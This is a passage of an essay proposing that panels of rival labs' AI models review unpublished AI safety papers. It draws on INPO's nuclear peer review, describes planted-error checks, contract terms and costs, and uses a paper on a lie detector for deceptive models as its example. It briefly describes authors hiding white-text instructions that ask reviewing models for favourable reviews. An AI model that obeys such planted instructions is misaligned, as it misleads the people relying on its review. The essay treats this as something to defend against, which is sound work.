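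INPO gave each site a grade from 1 to 5 and showed the results only to the utilities' chief executives and site managers. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site had a 4 had to explain it at the meeting, and a 5 meant a shutdown. INPO shared lessons with the whole industry through a private website, without naming the site.

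INPO's rules address several problems that Lab A and Lab B would have. According to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007), members must keep evaluation reports inside their own companies and may not use what they learn for commercial advantage. They also avoid bringing INPO's documents into lawsuits. Members don't have to share sensitive cost and marketing data. For AI labs, the equivalent might be release dates and computing budgets.

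The utilities also have strong reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant damages all of them, and the industry's mutual insurer charges lower premiums for sites with the best grades. A utility that left INPO would probably lose its insurance. AI labs share some of the reputational risk, since a serious incident at one lab could lead to restrictions on the others, but no insurer puts similar pressure on them.

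INPO also had to earn its authority. Starting in December 1984, its inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant, including staff asleep on the job. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, eventually ordered the plant to shut down. A panel convened by INPO then condemned the owner's recovery plan, and several executives lost their jobs in 1988. INPO's criticism was effective partly because the NRC could close the plant.

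By INPO's figures, a typical plant had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year in the early 1980s, and most plants had none by 2007. Equipment and regulation also changed over this period, so the drop can't all be credited to INPO. The oil spill commission thought INPO had helped but stressed that self-policing should only supplement government oversight. As a warning, it cited a voluntary programme from 2004 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed".

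Secrecy may also have kept the public from learning about safety problems. *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the regulator had held back about 12 public safety notices in two years because INPO had already warned the industry. GAO recommended that the regulator issue its notices anyway. An AI review body with private reports could also leave the public uninformed if regulators began to rely on it.

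This arrangement suits AI labs less well than nuclear plants. When the spill commission proposed something similar for oil companies, the Oil & Gas Journal noted that the companies would worry about exposing proprietary information, and that collective action by their executives raises antitrust concerns that are less of a problem for regulated utilities. AI labs resemble the oil companies in both respects. Having a rival's model do the review instead of its engineers would partly address the worry about proprietary information, since the model needn't retain what it reads.

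The campaign group Oil Change International quotes the commission's judgement that the American Petroleum Institute was unsuited to run such a body because it lobbied for the industry. By the same reasoning, an organisation that lobbies for AI labs would be a poor host for their research.

### Lab A's paper in the evaluator's panel

Suppose Lab A submits its unpublished paper on the lie detector to an evaluator that runs a panel. Nobody has published an account of such a review, so the procedure below combines methods that researchers have tried separately.

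Lab A first gives the evaluator the paper, code, data and full record of experiments, and marks what it considers secret. The evaluator reads everything, so it can judge whether a redaction hides something a critic would need. It then gives the complete files to an open-weight model on Lab A's own server, and the redacted files to closed models from other labs. If the open-weight model finds a serious fault in a redacted passage, the evaluator can ask Lab A to reconsider the redaction.

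The evaluator also converts the files to plain text and checks for instructions aimed at the critics. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers (2026)* cites evidence that authors can manipulate reviewing models, and one easy way would be to hide a request for a favourable review in white text.

The evaluator chooses the critics before anyone sees a review and promises to name all of them in its verdict. Otherwise, Lab A could try six models and mention only the two that reviewed the paper favourably. The choice of critics can change the result even when everyone acts honestly. When Awuni and colleagues had panels of models choose between pairs of answers, the make-up of the panel changed 18.5% of the outcomes.

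Models differ widely in how well they find errors, so variety alone is not a good reason to include one. Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors in 15 astrophysics papers and used a one-sentence prompt to ask three leading models for a referee's report. GPT-5.5 found 60% of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 37% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12%. With detailed instructions, Claude found 53% and Gemini found 37%, but GPT-5.5's result barely changed. The evaluator should write careful instructions, test each candidate on published safety papers, and drop any that find little the others miss.

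The evaluator could plant errors the way Zubeldia and colleagues did. They made four copies of each paper, left one clean and put four errors in each of the others. The objections to the clean copy would form the actual review, and the other three copies would show how well each critic was finding errors at the time. Twelve errors are too few to detect a weakened critic reliably, so the evaluator would add errors from other papers.

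Some of the planted flaws should be omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to eleven AI review systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were deletions, such as the removal of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures. A lie-detector paper could similarly omit how many versions of the detector the team tried, and a person with the experiment records could check for that directly.

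The evaluator should pool the critics' objections instead of taking a vote, which would discard any fault that only one model noticed. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 errors, 20 more than the best of them caught alone, while running the same model three times added nothing. But pooling produces a lot to read. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made 942 comments in total on the ten papers, about 94 per paper. At ten minutes per comment, a person would need nearly 16 hours for each paper. Many comments would be duplicates, which a program could group first.

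A human expert then sorts the objections into real faults, false alarms and questions for the authors. The expert doesn't know which model raised each one, so a preference for a brand can't affect the sorting. The evaluator also checks the expert by mixing in some objections to planted flaws. If the expert dismisses several of these as false alarms, the evaluator brings in a second person.

Suppose nine objections survive. Lab A's authors get two weeks to answer each one by correcting the paper, showing the objection is wrong, or accepting it as a limitation. If a critic wrote that the detector measures the length of answers, the authors could rerun it on honest and deceptive answers of equal length, but adding a sentence to admit the possibility would not be enough. The expert decides whether each reply settles the objection, and the authors can attach a note if they still disagree.

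The verdict should be a list of objections and replies, without an overall score, because a score can hide a serious error. *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models (2026)* planted one error in each of seven copies of a project and had several AI graders mark them. Only the copy with invented data lost a substantial part of its mark. The copy with a wrong main finding in its headline did not, though readers of a safety paper would want to know about such an error.

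The public would see the names and versions of the critics, how many planted flaws each one found, the objections that survived and the authors' replies. If Lab A had removed something important, the evaluator would say so and describe in general terms what it was. If Lab A never planned to publish the paper, the public version might give only the number of serious objections and how many remained open. Lab A could also ask for a review of the experimental plan before it ran anything, as GitHub's product does with code. Serious objections would be much easier to act on at that stage.

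### Contract terms that would have to change

The panel would need changes to the contracts between each model provider and the evaluator, and between the evaluator and Lab A.

- Lab B's terms would let the evaluator use its model on a competitor's research and pass the criticism on, and would let Lab A act on it but not train on the text.
- Lab B would promise not to store the files, or to delete them by a fixed date, and not to use them for any purpose of its own. INPO's rule against commercial advantage is a useful model for the wording.
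- Lab B would tell the evaluator if a filter blocked a request or a weaker model answered, and would give notice before closing the account.
- Lab A's agreement with the evaluator would list the models that may read each file.
- Lab A would agree in advance on narrow categories of redaction and give up any veto over the verdict.
- If the panel used an unreleased model, its owner would have to let Lab A see the answers.

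Current negotiations could make this harder, because the labs worry that evaluators will carry secrets to rivals. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that one idea under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time, and another would have lab employees watch them work. If the first rule applied to whole organisations, none could run panels for several labs at once. Applying it only to individuals would do less harm, since METR already keeps its Anthropic team's information from other staff. Reuters also saw a contract that can bar evaluation firms from publishing confidential information without the lab's consent. Unless "confidential" is defined narrowly, Lab A could use such a clause to suppress most of a verdict.

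### The case against

In Litvak's example, having three models review a paper would cost about 73 cents, although those papers came without code or long transcripts. The human work costs far more, because Lab A's staff have to prepare the files and answer objections, the evaluator needs an expert who understands lie detectors, and lawyers for several companies have to agree on terms. Few papers justify that effort, and Lab A could reasonably use its open-weight panel for the rest.

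Each extra provider also adds another place from which the paper could leak, while the benefit of extra critics falls quickly. Researchers estimate how many independent votes a panel is worth with the formula

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

where *n* is the number of judges and *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *SynthAVE (2026)*, a study of labels for online shopping, measured a correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With a correlation of 0.34, three judges are worth about 1.8 independent votes and nine are worth about 2.4. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)*, a panel of nine models from seven families was worth between 2.0 and 2.5, and adding judges beyond the fifth made almost no difference. These were judges choosing among fixed answers, and critics who write open-ended objections may overlap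 less, as Litvak's results suggest. Still, two or three closed models are probably enough.

The same research is a reason for caution when a panel finds no flaws. If three models find nothing wrong with Lab A's training method, readers may count this as three independent endorsements when it is worth fewer than two. An evaluator can reduce this risk by publishing how many planted flaws the panel missed, but busy managers may remember only that three labs' models approved.

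A panel might not beat the best single model. Zubeldia and colleagues built a reviewer, Skepthical, that combines models from three companies with programs that check mathematics and citations. On astrophysics papers it found 71% of the planted errors, compared with 61% for GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions. On machine-learning papers, which are closer to Lab A's work, GPT-5.5 alone found 81% and Skepthical 77%, a difference that chance could explain. If Lab A competes with OpenAI and can get only one rival's model, an OpenAI account might give it most of the benefit of a panel. OpenAI would have more to gain from a panel, because its model was already the strongest reviewer in that test.

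Better human review may be worth more than any of these arrangements. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites a study in which agents reviewed 72 student research projects. They reliably caught technical faults and problems with code and data, but missed problems of interpretation and context. Safety research depends heavily on interpretation. Even if a detector works exactly as the paper under review describes, Lab A might learn little from it about whether its next model will lie when the stakes are higher. An expert might do better to spend sixteen hours reading that paper closely than sorting 94 comments about it.

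Without a panel of models, a paper often gets no outside review at all. Few people understand this work well enough to criticise it, many of them work for competitors, and Lab A would worry about what they would remember afterwards. A panel also makes better use of the available experts, because it can check thousands of lines of code while the experts think about what the results mean. A trial could test whether the panel helps by giving one expert the paper alone and another the paper with the panel's criticisms, for the same number of hours, and counting the serious faults each one found.
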